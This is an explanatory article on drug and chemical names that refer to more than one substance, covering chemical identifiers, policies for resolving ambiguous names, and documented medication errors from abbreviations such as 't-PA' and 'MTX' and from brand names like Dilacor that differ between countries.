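# Drug and chemical names that match more than one substance

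## What does it mean for one name to fit several substances?

An ambiguous drug or chemical name correctly refers to two or more substances. Such names appear in prescriptions, laboratory reagent lists, patents and chemical databases. Many are abbreviations; others are brand names or everyday chemical words. Pharmacists, database search tools and AI agents that can place orders all have to settle on one substance before dispensing it, ordering it or looking up its hazards.

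Pharmacy Times' *Ambiguous and dangerous abbreviations* describes a prescription for "TAC 0.1% cream", to be applied twice daily. The doctor meant triamcinolone, a corticosteroid. But the *List of Error-Prone Abbreviations, Symbols, and Dose Designations* from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States (ISMP, 2024) gives at least three other meanings for "TAC": tacrolimus, which suppresses immune reactions; a numbing mixture of tetracaine, Adrenalin and cocaine; and the chemotherapy combination of Taxotere, Adriamycin and cyclophosphamide. The word "cream" rules out the chemotherapy, but it is less helpful for telling triamcinolone from tacrolimus, since both treat eczema and come in a 0.1% strength for the skin.

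The name-resolution step is the point at which a person or program matches a written name to one substance. Each substance the name could refer to is a candidate, and together they form the candidate set. On its own, "TAC" has four candidates, two of which are drug combinations, and the rest of the prescription narrows the set. A wrong-substance error occurs when the person or program settles on a substance the writer did not mean.

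### Kinds of name

Chemists derive a systematic name from a molecule's structure by following a set of rules, the best known of which are those of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC). A chemist who applies them correctly gets a name that fits only one structure, but the names are long. Heller, McNaught and colleagues (2015), in *InChI, the IUPAC International Chemical Identifier*, note that even professional chemists find the rules difficult and that misapplying them can produce ambiguous names.

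A nonproprietary name, or generic name, is the official name of a drug's active ingredient. The World Health Organization (WHO) selects the international ones. According to WHO's *Guidance on the use of international nonproprietary names (INNs) for pharmaceutical substances* (2017), the first list appeared in 1953 and the total had since reached about 9,300. WHO staff compare each proposed name with existing names and trademarks, experts must agree on it, and anyone with an interest then has four months to object. WHO wants every name to be distinctive in sound and spelling, and its policy is not to name mixtures.

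Companies own brand names, such as Prozac for fluoxetine. WHO does not assign brand names, but it tries to keep them from imitating nonproprietary names.

No authority assigns abbreviations, so a doctor who writes "TAC" has no register in which to check whether the letters are already in use. Trivial names such as "water" or "table salt" are much the same, since chemists settled them by use, often long before anyone knew the structures.

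### Identifiers

An identifier is a code that an organisation assigns to a substance or that software computes from the substance's structure. Four kinds of identifier matter for looking up drugs and chemicals.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Assigned or computed |
|---|---|---|
| CAS number | One substance, including some mixtures and materials of variable composition | Assigned in sequence by the Chemical Abstracts Service |
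| SMILES | One drawn structure, written as a line of text | Computed, but different programs can give different strings |
| InChIKey | One structure, as a fixed-length code | Computed by a single standard program |
| RxNorm concept code (RXCUI) | The shared meaning of a group of drug names | Assigned by the US National Library of Medicine |

A CAS number has no chemical meaning. Its last digit is a check digit, found by multiplying each of the other digits by its position counted from the right, adding the products, and taking the last digit of the sum. For caffeine, 58-08-2, which CAS gives as its example, the sum is 8×1 + 0×2 + 8×3 + 5×4 = 52, so the check digit is 2. The check catches most typing errors but not a valid number attached to the wrong compound, which CAS warns does happen in other organisations' data.

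A SMILES string depends on the order in which a program visits the atoms, so ethanol can be "CCO" or "OCC". Software makers wrote their own rules for choosing one standard string, and the rules disagreed. IUPAC and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started the InChI project in 2000 partly for that reason. An InChI is a string of layers. The first three give the formula, the connections between atoms and the positions of the hydrogens, and later layers give features such as charge, stereochemistry (the arrangement of the atoms in space) and isotopes. An InChIKey is a 27-character key made from the InChI, with 14 characters in its first block, according to the tutorial *Chemoinformatics-based enumeration of chemical libraries*. Heller and colleagues explain that the software makes the first block by running the first three layers through a cryptographic hash function, keeping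 65 bits and writing them as capital letters. For the second block, it hashes the remaining layers, including stereochemistry and isotopes, and keeps 37 bits. A single letter records added or missing protons. Two mirror-image molecules therefore share a first block and differ in the second. Two unrelated structures can in principle receive the same key, but the chance of even one first-block collision in a database of a billion compounds is about 1.3%.

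RxNorm covers the names of drugs available in the United States. According to the National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview*, RxNorm's editors group the names that hospitals and drug databases use into concepts and give each concept a code. For example, 198013 stands for a 250 mg naproxen tablet. Concepts have different levels of detail. Fluoxetine (an "ingredient"), fluoxetine hydrochloride (a "precise ingredient") and Prozac (a "brand name") each have their own code.

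These codes help only after somebody has chosen the substance. If a program attaches the InChIKey of tacrolimus to an order for triamcinolone, the identifier is valid but belongs to the wrong drug. Computed identifiers can also disagree with the structures stored beside them, as *Consistency of systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases* (Akhondi, Kors and Muresan, 2012) found by comparing the two.

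### How a name comes to fit several substances

One abbreviation can stand for several drugs because there are few short strings of letters and many drugs. "T3" is a common abbreviation for Tylenol with codeine No. 3, a painkiller, and also a name for liothyronine, a thyroid hormone. Readers have taken "MTX" to mean either methotrexate or mitoxantrone.

A brand name becomes ambiguous when companies use it for different ingredients. In the United States, Flomax is tamsulosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate. In Italy, a company has sold morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory drug, under the same name.

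A group name covers several related compounds or their mixture, as "xylene" does. "Triglyceride" is an extreme example: Akhondi, Muresan and colleagues (2015), in *Ambiguity of non-systematic chemical identifiers within and between small-molecule databases*, found it attached to about 14,000 compounds in the Human Metabolome Database, a collection of small molecules from the human body. The right match for a group name may be the group itself. If someone who asks for xylene wants the mixture, a program that picks one isomer (one of the compounds with the same formula but a different arrangement of atoms) makes a wrong-substance error. A CAS number can designate a mixture, but Heller and colleagues list mixtures and positional isomers among the things that InChI handles badly. Software that stores only InChIKeys will therefore tend to force a choice of one compound even when the writer meant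 the group.

The last cause is omission. WHO usually gives a nonproprietary name only to the active part of the molecule, so that it doesn't have to name every salt and ester (an ester is a compound of an acid with an alcohol). Users have to add the rest, as in "mepyramine maleate", and often don't. Whether this matters depends on the task. Some of the source names that the National Library of Medicine groups under its 250 mg naproxen tablet mention naproxen sodium. This grouping may be good enough for matching records between two hospitals, but not for a chemist weighing out powder, because 250 mg of naproxen sodium contains only about 228 mg of naproxen. Names can also leave out stereochemistry. The antibiotic ofloxacin consists of two mirror-image forms, one of which is itself a drug, levofloxacin. Akhondi and colleagues found the name "ofloxacin" on two different structures in the Human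 Metabolome Database.

A name can be ambiguous at one level of detail but not at another, so a program can't count the candidate substances without first determining which level its user needs.

A check for ambiguity also has to cover more than one source. Akhondi and colleagues found that "floxuridine" occurs in both ChEBI and ChEMBL, two databases of biologically relevant compounds, with structures that do not match. A person who searched only one of them could miss the conflict. Similarly, a search for Flomax in a vocabulary limited to American drugs cannot find the Italian product. A single match in one source is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a name has only one meaning.

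### Synonyms and look-alikes

A substance can have many names without any of them being ambiguous. Ampicillin, another antibiotic, is also called "Penbritin", "ABPC" and "AY-6108". The extra names make literature searches harder, but a reader who knows the name "Penbritin" will connect it with only one substance. According to Heller and colleagues, a chemical identifier must be unambiguous, so that no other substance has the same label, but it need not be unique, provided that the synonym lists for different substances do not overlap. In practice, these lists do overlap, since the databases also list "AMP" as a name for ampicillin, and biochemists use "AMP" for adenosine monophosphate.

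Ambiguity also differs from confusion between two names that look or sound alike. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who received trazodone, an antidepressant, instead of tramadol, a painkiller, and fell after taking it. Each name has only one meaning, but someone mistook one for the other, so even a perfect table of the substances each name could refer to would not have helped. ISMP publishes a separate *List of Confused Drug Names* for such pairs. The safeguards that ISMP (2024) suggests there mostly concern how people read and type names, such as requiring users to type at least the first five letters into computer systems.

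The TAC prescription went wrong in this second way. The doctor wrote in a hurry and the "C" looked like a "Z", so the technician typed the short code "TAZ1". That code called up Tazorac, a brand of tazarotene for acne and psoriasis, and the pharmacy dispensed it. Tazarotene was never in the candidate set of "TAC", so the error happened before anyone resolved the name the doctor had written. One prescription can carry both hazards, and reports of harm do not always distinguish them. The list of error-prone abbreviations includes "TAF" and "TDF", two forms of the antiviral drug tenofovir, because readers swap them. The list gives each one a single intended meaning, so not every entry is an ambiguous name.

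### Three policies and what counts as an error

When the candidate set has more than one member, a person or program can follow one of three policies.

The most-common policy resolves a name to the candidate it usually refers to. When the writer meant another candidate, the result is a wrong-substance error. If writers use a name for its most common meaning in a share *p* of cases, the policy is wrong in the remaining 1 − *p*. A name that means one drug nine times in ten therefore gives ten wrong substances in every hundred lookups, and the policy itself gives no warning of them. The policy also needs a good estimate of which meaning is most common. One proposal for merging chemical databases is to take a vote, assigning each name to the compound that most databases attach it to. Akhondi and colleagues object that databases copy from one another, so one mistaken entry can be counted several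 times. Even without copying, a vote measures how often databases list a meaning, which can differ from how often doctors or chemists intend it.

Under the ask policy, the program shows the candidates to the person who used the name, or asks them an open question. ISMP requires health workers to clarify an uncertain abbreviation with the person who used it. The policy can err by asking when the available information already settles the matter. "TAC 0.1% cream" may be such a case, because in the United States tacrolimus for the skin comes as an ointment, and a pharmacist who knows this has one plausible candidate left. ISMP observes that tracking down the meaning of abbreviations takes time and sometimes delays care. The policy can also err by ending with a wrong answer. The person may click the wrong line, the list may lack the substance they meant, or the question may reach someone who is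 only passing the name along and guesses. The result is a wrong-substance error that a person has confirmed.

The refuse policy returns no substance and stops the action that depends on it. This step therefore cannot pick the wrong substance, but it can refuse a name that could have been resolved. The National Library of Medicine uses a mild version of this policy in RxNorm, where a name that is too ambiguous gets a code but no normalized name. About 40% of source names have no normalized name, but that figure also includes everything outside RxNorm's scope, such as medical devices and foods, so it doesn't measure how often names are refused for ambiguity.

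"Needlessly" and "could have been resolved" both need a standard. A workable one is whether a competent person with the same order or document, and no chance to ask, would have settled on the substance the writer meant. By that standard, a program that has the whole prescription can be asking needlessly when it asks which substance is meant, while the same question can be necessary if the program has only three letters typed in a search box. Measuring any of these errors also requires knowing what the writer meant, which studies of databases usually lack. Akhondi and colleagues counted the names with several structures but did not determine which pairings were correct, so their figures show how often a lookup returns more than one structure, but not how often the wrong one would be chosen.

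## Which drug abbreviations stand for more than one medicine, and what harm has followed?

"TAC" is one of 24 entries for drug-name abbreviations in the error-prone list that ISMP published in 2024. ISMP compiles the list from voluntary reports by health workers, and says every item on it has contributed to a harmful or potentially harmful medication error (ISMP, 2024). An entry therefore shows that someone has misread the abbreviation, but not how often this happens, because many mistakes go unreported and nobody counts the times a pharmacist reads "MTX" correctly. Because of this underreporting, an abbreviation that isn't on the list may still be unsafe.

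The table gives the intended meanings and misreadings from ISMP's list, with a likely reason for each confusion.

| Abbreviation | Intended drug | What readers took it for | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTX | methotrexate | mitoxantrone | The letters fit both names |
| AZT | zidovudine | azithromycin, azathioprine or aztreonam | The letters fit all the names except zidovudine |
| TAC | triamcinolone or tacrolimus | the other of these two, or one of two drug combinations | Several meanings are in use |
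| MgSO4 | magnesium sulfate | morphine sulfate | One letter separates it from MSO4 |
| MSO4 | morphine sulfate | magnesium sulfate | One letter separates it from MgSO4 |
| TPA | alteplase | tenecteplase, tranexamic acid or, less often, reteplase | It is also the name of a drug class, and it resembles TXA |
| TNK | tenecteplase | alteplase | Hospitals use both drugs in similar settings |
| TXA | tranexamic acid | alteplase | One letter separates it from TPA |

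AZT is short for azidothymidine, an older name for the HIV drug zidovudine. Zidovudine has no A or T in it, so a reader who doesn't know the older name may take AZT to mean an antibiotic (azithromycin or aztreonam) or azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system.

### Double meanings and misreadings

"TAC" has more than one correct meaning. "DPT" can mean either the diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine or a mixture of Demerol, Phenergan and Thorazine. Mahmud, Phillips and Holquist (2002), who worked on medication errors at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), listed "DPT" in a short table of confusions in the trade magazine *Drug Topics*. Clinicians use "TPA" both for alteplase and for the whole class of tissue plasminogen activators, which includes alteplase, tenecteplase and reteplase.

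"MgSO4" is the chemical formula of magnesium sulfate and does not stand for more than one medicine. A reader who takes it for morphine has misread it as "MSO4", a look-alike error like confusing trazodone with tramadol.

MTX and AZT are harder to classify. ISMP lists one intended drug for each, which would make any other reading a mistake. But nobody assigns drug abbreviations, so nobody can rule that a doctor who writes "MTX" for mitoxantrone is wrong, and a program cannot tell from the letters which convention the writer followed. It is safer for the program to keep mitoxantrone as a possible meaning of "MTX".

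Bad handwriting is a separate problem from ambiguous abbreviations. ISMP puts a dagger beside the items on its list that are relevant mostly to handwritten text, such as "cc", which people have misread as "u" for units. None of the 24 entries for drug-name abbreviations has a dagger, although one describes a visual error. Somebody mistook "HCTZ", the blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide, for hydrocortisone after reading it as "HCT250 mg", apparently seeing the Z as a 2.

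In *Impact of Illegible Prescriptions on Dispensing Practice*, 59 South African pharmacy workers read five illegible prescriptions. For each prescription, 70% to 84% of their interpretations were wrong or "unsure", and "unsure" was always the more common of the two. Typing makes an abbreviation legible, but a typed "MTX" can still stand for two drugs. Mahmud and colleagues named poor handwriting as the main cause of abbreviation errors up to 2002, but added that health workers were finding typed abbreviations prone to misinterpretation too.

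### Methotrexate or mitoxantrone

Mahmud and colleagues reported both meanings of "MTX" but described no injury from either. The official labels show how much information an order needs for a reader to tell the two drugs apart.

Methotrexate and mitoxantrone are both toxic cancer drugs that doctors also use against immune diseases. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for methotrexate injection covers acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, non-Hodgkin lymphoma, bone cancer, breast cancer and several other tumours, as well as rheumatoid arthritis and psoriasis. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for mitoxantrone gives doses for multiple sclerosis, prostate cancer that no longer responds to hormone treatment, and acute nonlymphocytic leukaemia in adults. Doctors set many of these doses in milligrams per square metre of the patient's body surface, which is about 1.7 m² for a typical adult.

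The next table compares some made-up orders with the two labels.

| Order | Methotrexate | Mitoxantrone |
|---|---|---|
| MTX 7.5 mg into a muscle, once a week | Fits (rheumatoid arthritis) | Excluded by route |
| MTX 12 mg into the spinal fluid | Fits (leukaemia around the brain and spinal cord) | Excluded by route |
| MTX 3,000 mg/m² into a vein over 24 hours | Fits (lymphoma) | Excluded by dose |
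| MTX 12 mg/m² into a vein every 3 months | No matching schedule | Fits (multiple sclerosis) |
| MTX 12 mg/m² into a vein on days 1 to 3, with cytarabine | Dose fits, but no matching schedule | Fits (acute nonlymphocytic leukaemia) |
| MTX 12 mg/m² into a vein, for "acute leukaemia" | Fits | Fits |
| MTX 20 mg into a vein | Fits (psoriasis) | Fits (12 mg/m² for a typical adult) |

The route is the strongest clue, because mitoxantrone is given only into a vein. The boxed warning on Hospira's *MitoXANTRONE Injection, USP (concentrate)* (2025) forbids injecting it under the skin, into a muscle or into an artery, and states that injecting it into the spinal fluid can cause severe, permanent injury. An order for any of these routes except the artery points to methotrexate. A program that matches on numbers alone could misread the spinal order in the table, because 12 mg is an ordinary spinal dose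 of methotrexate for a child between three and nine, and 12 is also the usual figure for mitoxantrone, in milligrams per square metre.

A high dose is almost as good a clue as the route. The highest single dose on the mitoxantrone label is 14 mg/m², while methotrexate doses can reach 8,000 mg/m² for lymphoma and 12,000 mg/m² for bone cancer. Patients given methotrexate at 500 mg/m² or more must also receive leucovorin, which limits damage to healthy cells, so leucovorin on the same order points to methotrexate.

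Methotrexate and mitoxantrone are hardest to tell apart at low intravenous doses. For acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, the methotrexate label allows 10 to 5,000 mg/m² on an individualised schedule, and that range includes every dose on the mitoxantrone label. If an order lists the disease only as "acute leukaemia", the reader can't tell from the dose which drug is meant. The last order in the table is even less clear because it omits the disease and gives the dose in milligrams rather than mg/m². Adding "once a week" would identify the drug as methotrexate, since the mitoxantrone label has no weekly schedule.

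The other drugs on an order do not always show which drug an abbreviation means. Mahmud and colleagues point out that the names of two chemotherapy protocols, MIME and MINE, differ by one letter. MIME consists of mitoguazone, ifosfamide, methotrexate and etoposide, and MINE of mesna, ifosfamide, mitoxantrone and etoposide. "MTX with ifosfamide and etoposide" therefore fits both protocols, and a one-letter typing error in the protocol's name would change whether "MTX" is read as methotrexate or mitoxantrone.

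Labels are also an imperfect test of which drug was meant, because doctors may prescribe a drug for a disease its label does not mention. An order that fits only one label is strong evidence for that drug, but a program should rule out the other drug only if the ordered route or dose would make it dangerous.

### Two opium tinctures

In August 2000 the FDA received a report about an order for "DTO" for a 13-day-old girl. Mahmud and colleagues explain that the letters stand for "deodorized tincture of opium", but that people have wrongly used them for "diluted tincture of opium", which contains 1/25 as much opium. Someone corrected the error before the baby received the drug. Mahmud and colleagues do not say which preparation the prescriber wanted, but they warn that the mistake could have killed her, which suggests that she nearly got the strong tincture instead of the weak one.

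Both expansions start with the same letter and end with the same three words. An order that gives the dose as a volume may look normal, because the same few drops can be a sensible amount of one tincture and 25 times too much of the other. Checking the active ingredient would not catch the mistake either, since both contain opium. The abbreviation is ambiguous about strength, so a program that stores only the substance cannot detect the problem.

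Reference works disagree on what the abbreviation means. ISMP's entry lists "diluted tincture of opium, or deodorized tincture of opium (Paregoric)" as the intended meaning and plain tincture of opium as the misreading. Since paregoric is a weak preparation, the entry classes deodorized tincture as the weak product, whereas Mahmud and colleagues class it as the strong one. A program that relied on only one of these sources could get the strength wrong by a factor of 25 without detecting a conflict.

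### Harm from "TPA"

The clearest record of harm involves the abbreviations for alteplase and tenecteplase, two drugs that dissolve blood clots. Doctors give them after some strokes and heart attacks, when minutes matter, and an overdose can cause fatal bleeding in the brain.

*Wairarapa District Health Board*, an investigation report by New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, describes the death of an 82-year-old man who came to hospital with a stroke on a Friday night in late 2011. The hospital had adopted another hospital's stroke protocol, which called for "t-PA" at 0.9 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to 90 mg. The junior doctor had learned "t-PA" as the name of a family of three drugs and did not know which one the protocol meant. A nurse told him that the emergency department stocked only tenecteplase. The pack gave a maximum of 50 mg, not 90 mg, so he telephoned the hospital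 that had written the protocol.

The doctor who took his call did not know the answer and asked a senior colleague, who was on the telephone about something else. The colleague thought the question was about a heart attack, for which tenecteplase would have been correct, and said yes. Although the hospital pharmacy had alteplase the whole time, the patient received tenecteplase at the dose meant for alteplase. He bled into his brain the next morning and died on the Monday.

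The hospital's own review concluded that the ambiguous abbreviation "t-PA" was the root cause and that the error would have been very unlikely if the protocol had said "alteplase". The Commissioner accepted that the protocol gave no guidance on the drug, but found that the hospital should have reviewed the protocol before adopting it and that the doctor should have called his own consultant.

A national alert, the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Alteplase or tenecteplase?* (2017), lists two deaths and one case of serious harm involving these drugs. It attributes only one of the three, the 2011 death, to the abbreviation. In another case, staff gave tenecteplase when the doctor had prescribed alteplase. In the third, staff chose tenecteplase because they had no alteplase at hand, then administered it by the method for alteplase.

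*Pharmacists Shouldn't Use TPA Abbreviations*, published in Pharmacy Times, describes two US cases from 2003 in which nurses read "t-PA 8 mg IV" and "t-PA 7 mg IV" as orders for tenecteplase and gave those amounts to stroke patients who should have had alteplase. The doses may have contributed to the mistake. Clinicians give the first tenth of an alteplase dose as a quick injection and the rest over an hour. At 0.9 mg per kilogram, 8 mg and 7 mg would be the first tenth for patients of about 89 and 78 kg. The orders may have listed only this part and left out the full dose, which would have been too high for tenecteplase and could have alerted the nurses.

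In another case, stating the full dose did prevent the error. *Be Careful of Using Drug Abbreviations* (Pharmacy Times, 2019) describes a prescriber who confused "tPA" (alteplase) with "TXA" and ordered 87.75 mg of tranexamic acid for a stroke patient. Tranexamic acid keeps clots from dissolving, the opposite of what the patient needed. A pharmacist noticed that the dose was unusual for tranexamic acid and called the prescriber, who changed the order to alteplase. (87.75 mg is exactly the alteplase dose for someone who weighs 97.5 kg.) The prescriber had mixed up the drugs before writing the order, which gave the wrong drug's full name and so was not ambiguous. In a second case in the same article, a practitioner took tranexamic acid instead of alteplase from a dispensing cabinet and the patient received it, which delayed the right treatment.

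Even when a pharmacist identifies the right drug from an abbreviation, the patient can get the wrong form or amount. *Think Twice Before Using This Abbreviation* describes an emergency call from a radiology department asking the pharmacy to "prepare t-PA". Radiology usually wanted a small syringe of alteplase for unblocking a catheter, so the pharmacist sent 2 mg. The patient needed 100 mg, 50 times as much. The pharmacist had assumed the department wanted what it usually ordered, which was sensible given what the caller had told him.

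The FDA has received reports of stroke patients who got tenecteplase or reteplase by accident. *Choosing the Correct "-ase" in Acute Ischemic Stroke* identifies the abbreviations as a primary factor, along with the drugs' use in similar settings. These reports don't show how often the mix-ups happen. *Alteplase- and Tenecteplase-Related Errors and Risk Mitigation Strategies* (Ro, Taylor and Jones, 2024) reviewed a larger set of 92 medication errors in stroke treatment, which Pennsylvania hospitals reported in 2021 and 2022. Wrong doses were the most common type, at 48%. Many of the alteplase errors happened while staff were calculating, preparing or giving the drug, and clearer names would not have prevented those.

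For years, a diagnosis of stroke meant alteplase and a heart attack usually meant tenecteplase, and the New Zealand alert relies on that rule. But the FDA approved tenecteplase for stroke in March 2025, as *Tenecteplase is here* reports, so in the United States the diagnosis no longer settles which drug a writer means. A program that learned the older rule would now misread some orders. The dose can still distinguish the two drugs. *Tenecteplase compared to alteplase in real-world outcome*, a study of Swedish hospitals, gives the usual stroke doses as 0.25 mg per kilogram for tenecteplase, with a maximum of 25 mg, and 0.9 mg per kilogram for alteplase, with a maximum of 90 mg. An 80 kg patient would therefore receive 20 mg of tenecteplase or 72 mg of alteplase. *Should we switch to tenecteplase for all ischemic strokes?* argues for using tenecteplase alone in stroke, partly because emergency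 departments that keep both drugs risk mixing up the doses.

### How clinicians read abbreviations in tests

Error reports don't show how often clinicians misread an abbreviation, because they don't record how often it is used, so researchers have also tested clinicians directly. Most of these tests use general medical shorthand rather than drug names. Jayatilake and Oyibo (2023), in *Interpretation and Misinterpretation of Medical Abbreviations Found in Patient Medical Records*, asked 46 doctors and nurses at an English hospital what 20 abbreviations from patients' records meant. They counted an answer as correct if it matched what the staff who used the abbreviation meant. The average score was 32%. Senior doctors averaged 38%, doctors in training 41% and nurses 23%.

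This result is less alarming than it sounds, partly because the test was hard. The researchers chose abbreviations that at least one of them did not know and showed them without the surrounding sentence. The remaining 68% also includes people who wrote "do not know", which is much safer than a confident wrong answer. Some items did produce confident wrong answers. For "LBP", which the writer used to mean lower back pain, 26 of the 46 people wrote "lying blood pressure" and another eight wrote "low blood pressure".

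Doctors can misread abbreviations even when they see them in context. *Auto-expansion software prompting reduces abbreviation use in electronic hospital discharge letters* summarises a 2015 study in which general practitioners in Sydney saw the six most common abbreviations from a hospital's discharge letters in their original context, and up to 47% of the doctors misread them.

*Pharmacist and Physician Interpretation of Abbreviations for Acetaminophen* tested short labels for the painkiller acetaminophen (paracetamol) that could go on consumer packages. Researchers put several candidates, such as "Ac", "Ace" and "Acm", into hypothetical prescriptions along with the established "APAP". Pharmacists often failed to recognise the new abbreviations, but in 750 responses, only one pharmacist, who read "Ac" as aspirin, would have dispensed a different drug without checking with the prescriber.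 Recognition rose when the prescription also mentioned hydrocodone, an opioid that manufacturers often combine with acetaminophen, and reached 85% for "Acm".

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The English survey counted every failure to give the intended meaning, while the figure of one in 750 includes only pharmacists who would have gone ahead with the wrong drug. Most people who don't understand an abbreviation know that they don't, and a pharmacist can call the prescriber. Still, one in 750 is probably too low for MTX. The new labels puzzled readers because they had no well-known rival meaning, but a reader who takes "MTX" for the wrong drug may feel no doubt. Pharmacists may also be more careful in a test than at the end of a shift.

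### Do bans work?

ISMP tells health workers not to abbreviate drug names. It allows an exception for products with many ingredients, such as vitamins, when the name does not fit in a computer field, but not for drugs on its high-alert medication lists. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, requires them to include "MS", "MSO4" and "MgSO4" on their own "do not use" lists. ISMP considers a ban on all abbreviations "exceedingly unlikely", and asks people to define any ambiguous ones they use.

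Direct evidence that banning drug abbreviations reduces their use is hard to find. The closest result comes from the study of discharge letters, in which abbreviation use fell after software began prompting doctors to expand abbreviations as they typed. That study was a before-and-after comparison of general abbreviations and did not test a ban. Electronic prescribing may also help. *Risk factors for medication errors in the electronic and manual prescription* found that abbreviations were more likely in handwritten prescriptions than in electronic ones at a Brazilian hospital.

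ISMP (2024) reported that 52% of hospitals said they followed its advice on vaccine safety in full, 35% in part and 13% not at all. The advice includes avoiding vaccine abbreviations, but also using standard order sets and requiring an order before every vaccination. A hospital could therefore fall short without using any abbreviations, so these figures are weak evidence of how many hospitals use them.

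The abbreviation "tPA" remains in use despite many warnings. ISMP and the FDA warned against it in a joint notice, ISMP's *FDA Advise-ERR* (2015), and two years later the New Zealand alert told hospitals never to abbreviate these drugs. Yet SUNY Downstate's *Tenecteplase education pharmacy update* (2025), training material from a teaching hospital in New York, still uses both "TNK" and "tPA". After the death in 2011, both New Zealand hospitals replaced "t-PA" with "alteplase" throughout their stroke protocols. This removed the ambiguity from the protocols, but staff can still say "t-PA" on the telephone.

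## How can one brand name be a different drug in another country?

A brand name, even written in full, can mean different drugs in different countries. Pharmacy Times' *Travel Alert* (2008) describes an American man with high blood pressure who ran out of Dilacor XR on a trip to Serbia. Dilacor XR is a slow-release form of diltiazem, and his doctor had prescribed 120 mg a day. A Serbian pharmacist gave him 0.25 mg tablets of Dilacor, which in Serbia was a brand of digoxin, a drug for heart failure and abnormal heart rhythms.

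The man didn't notice the change and kept taking the tablets after he got home. *Drug brand name may not have same ingredient in another country*, an article for patients, adds that he took an extra tablet each day because he felt his blood pressure medicine wasn't working. By the third day he was vomiting and had headaches and chest pain. An emergency doctor discovered the error, and the hospital admitted him and gave him an antidote that stops digoxin from working.

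The prescribed dose of 120 mg would have required 480 of the Serbian tablets, so comparing the dose with the strength on the box would have revealed the mistake. Knowing that the man had high blood pressure would also have suggested that digoxin was the wrong drug, but it would have been less useful in South America. Dilacor was a brand of verapamil in Brazil and of barnidipine in Argentina, according to Pharmacist's Letter's *Brand names are used for different drugs in different countries*. Both are calcium channel blockers, like diltiazem, and all three lower blood pressure.

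### Why brand names diverge

WHO coordinates nonproprietary names, so pharmacists in Belgrade and Boston both know digoxin by that name. There are exceptions, such as acetaminophen, which most of the world calls paracetamol. SafeMedicationUse.ca warns that travellers who don't know these are the same drug could take too much of it. Neither name refers to any other drug, though.

Nobody does the same for brand names. Companies propose them, and each regulator accepts or rejects them for its own country or region. Lizano-Díez, Figueiredo-Escribá and colleagues suggest in *Prevention strategies to identify LASA errors* (LASA means "look-alike, sound-alike") that timing partly explains the lack of a common policy. Regulators in the United States and Europe usually authorise a new medicine at different times, which makes its names harder to track, and the gap grows as the company moves into other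 countries.

### What the US and EU regulators check

FDA's *Best Practices in Developing Proprietary Names for Human Prescription Drug Products* (2020) describes how the US regulator checks a proposed name. Reviewers enter the name into a program called POCA, which scores its similarity to existing names in spelling and sound. The search returns names with a combined score of at least 55%, and nearly identical names generally score 70% or more. Reviewers also compare the name with confidential proposals from other companies and test how health professionals on the FDA's staff respond to it.

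In this guidance, the FDA recommends against any name that is identical or nearly identical to that of a foreign product with an entirely different ingredient, even if the company plans to sell its own product only in the United States. It cites the Dilacor case as the reason. The guidance is not binding. The two databases it gives as examples for the POCA search, Drugs@FDA and RxNorm, are American, so a company that wants to follow the advice has to look for foreign names elsewhere.

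One route to approval in the European Union, the centralised procedure, gives a medicine one authorisation and normally one name throughout the EU. A review group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) compares the proposed name with a register of medicines authorised in the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, and with names that companies have proposed but not yet used. National agencies then have 30 days to object, for example because the name sounds like a local product when pronounced in their language. EMA's *Guideline on the acceptability of names for human medicinal products* (2023) also covers names accepted in other regions, but only where the active substance is the same and the product's profile differs, so it would not cover a case like Dilacor, where the substances differ.

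Companies can also seek approval outside the centralised procedure. As Lizano-Díez and colleagues explain, each national agency then compares the name only with products in its own country, so one name can refer to different drugs even within the EU. In the FDA's data from 2003, Doxal was doxepin, an antidepressant, in Finland and doxycycline, an antibiotic, in Austria. Acepril is harder to identify from context, because it was lisinopril in Denmark, enalapril in Hungary and captopril in the United Kingdom, and all three treat high blood pressure.

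### How many names have a second meaning

The FDA published a warning about foreign brand names in January 2006. Its staff had compared single-ingredient products sold in the United States in 2003 with those in 28 other industrialised countries, and found 18 foreign products with the same brand name as an American medicine but a different active ingredient. These 18 products share 15 American names, because Dilacor matches three of them and Antagon, a fertility drug in the United States, matches two. The table shows some of the names.

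| Brand name | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Dilacor | diltiazem (heart conditions) | digoxin (Serbia), verapamil (Brazil), barnidipine (Argentina) |
| Flomax | tamsulosin (enlarged prostate) | morniflumate, an anti-inflammatory (Italy) |
| Norpramin | desipramine (depression) | omeprazole, for ulcers (Spain) |
| Rubex | doxorubicin (cancer) | vitamin C (Ireland) |
| Urex | methenamine (urinary infection) | furosemide, a water pill (Australia) |
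| Aldactone | spironolactone (a water pill) | potassium canrenoate, also a water pill (Germany and three other countries) |

The true number was probably higher. The FDA left out controlled drugs and hospital-only drugs, concentrated on prescription medicines, and described its list as probably incomplete. But it considered a mix-up relatively unlikely for four of the 15 names because the products come in different forms. Hexalen, for example, is an ovarian cancer drug in the United States and was an antiseptic mouthwash in Greece.

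The list also uses data from 2003. Companies withdraw and rename products, so Dilacor, Flomax or Norpramin may no longer have both meanings. A program that used the list would have to check each entry against the relevant country's current product register.

The FDA also found 105 American brand names that closely resemble a foreign name for a different drug. Prozac, for instance, is one letter away from Prazac, a Danish brand of the blood-pressure drug prazosin. These names are not identical, but they could mislead the same traveller. The agency said that about three quarters of American prescriptions at the time used brand names.

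HealthDay (2006) reported that a leading consumer group thought the FDA was highlighting the danger to support the Bush administration's campaign against importing drugs. That may explain the timing of the warning, but anyone could confirm the matching names in a drug directory. The warning's evidence of harm was weaker, and consisted mainly of the Dilacor case.

Researchers later compared US brand names that the FDA approved from 2006 through 2018 with foreign names in WHODrug, an international dictionary of medicines. They found 27 US names that were identical to 38 foreign brand names for drugs with different ingredients, and 74 that were highly similar to 93 foreign names. They then searched for medication errors involving these drugs and found reports for only one pair, whose names were similar but not identical.

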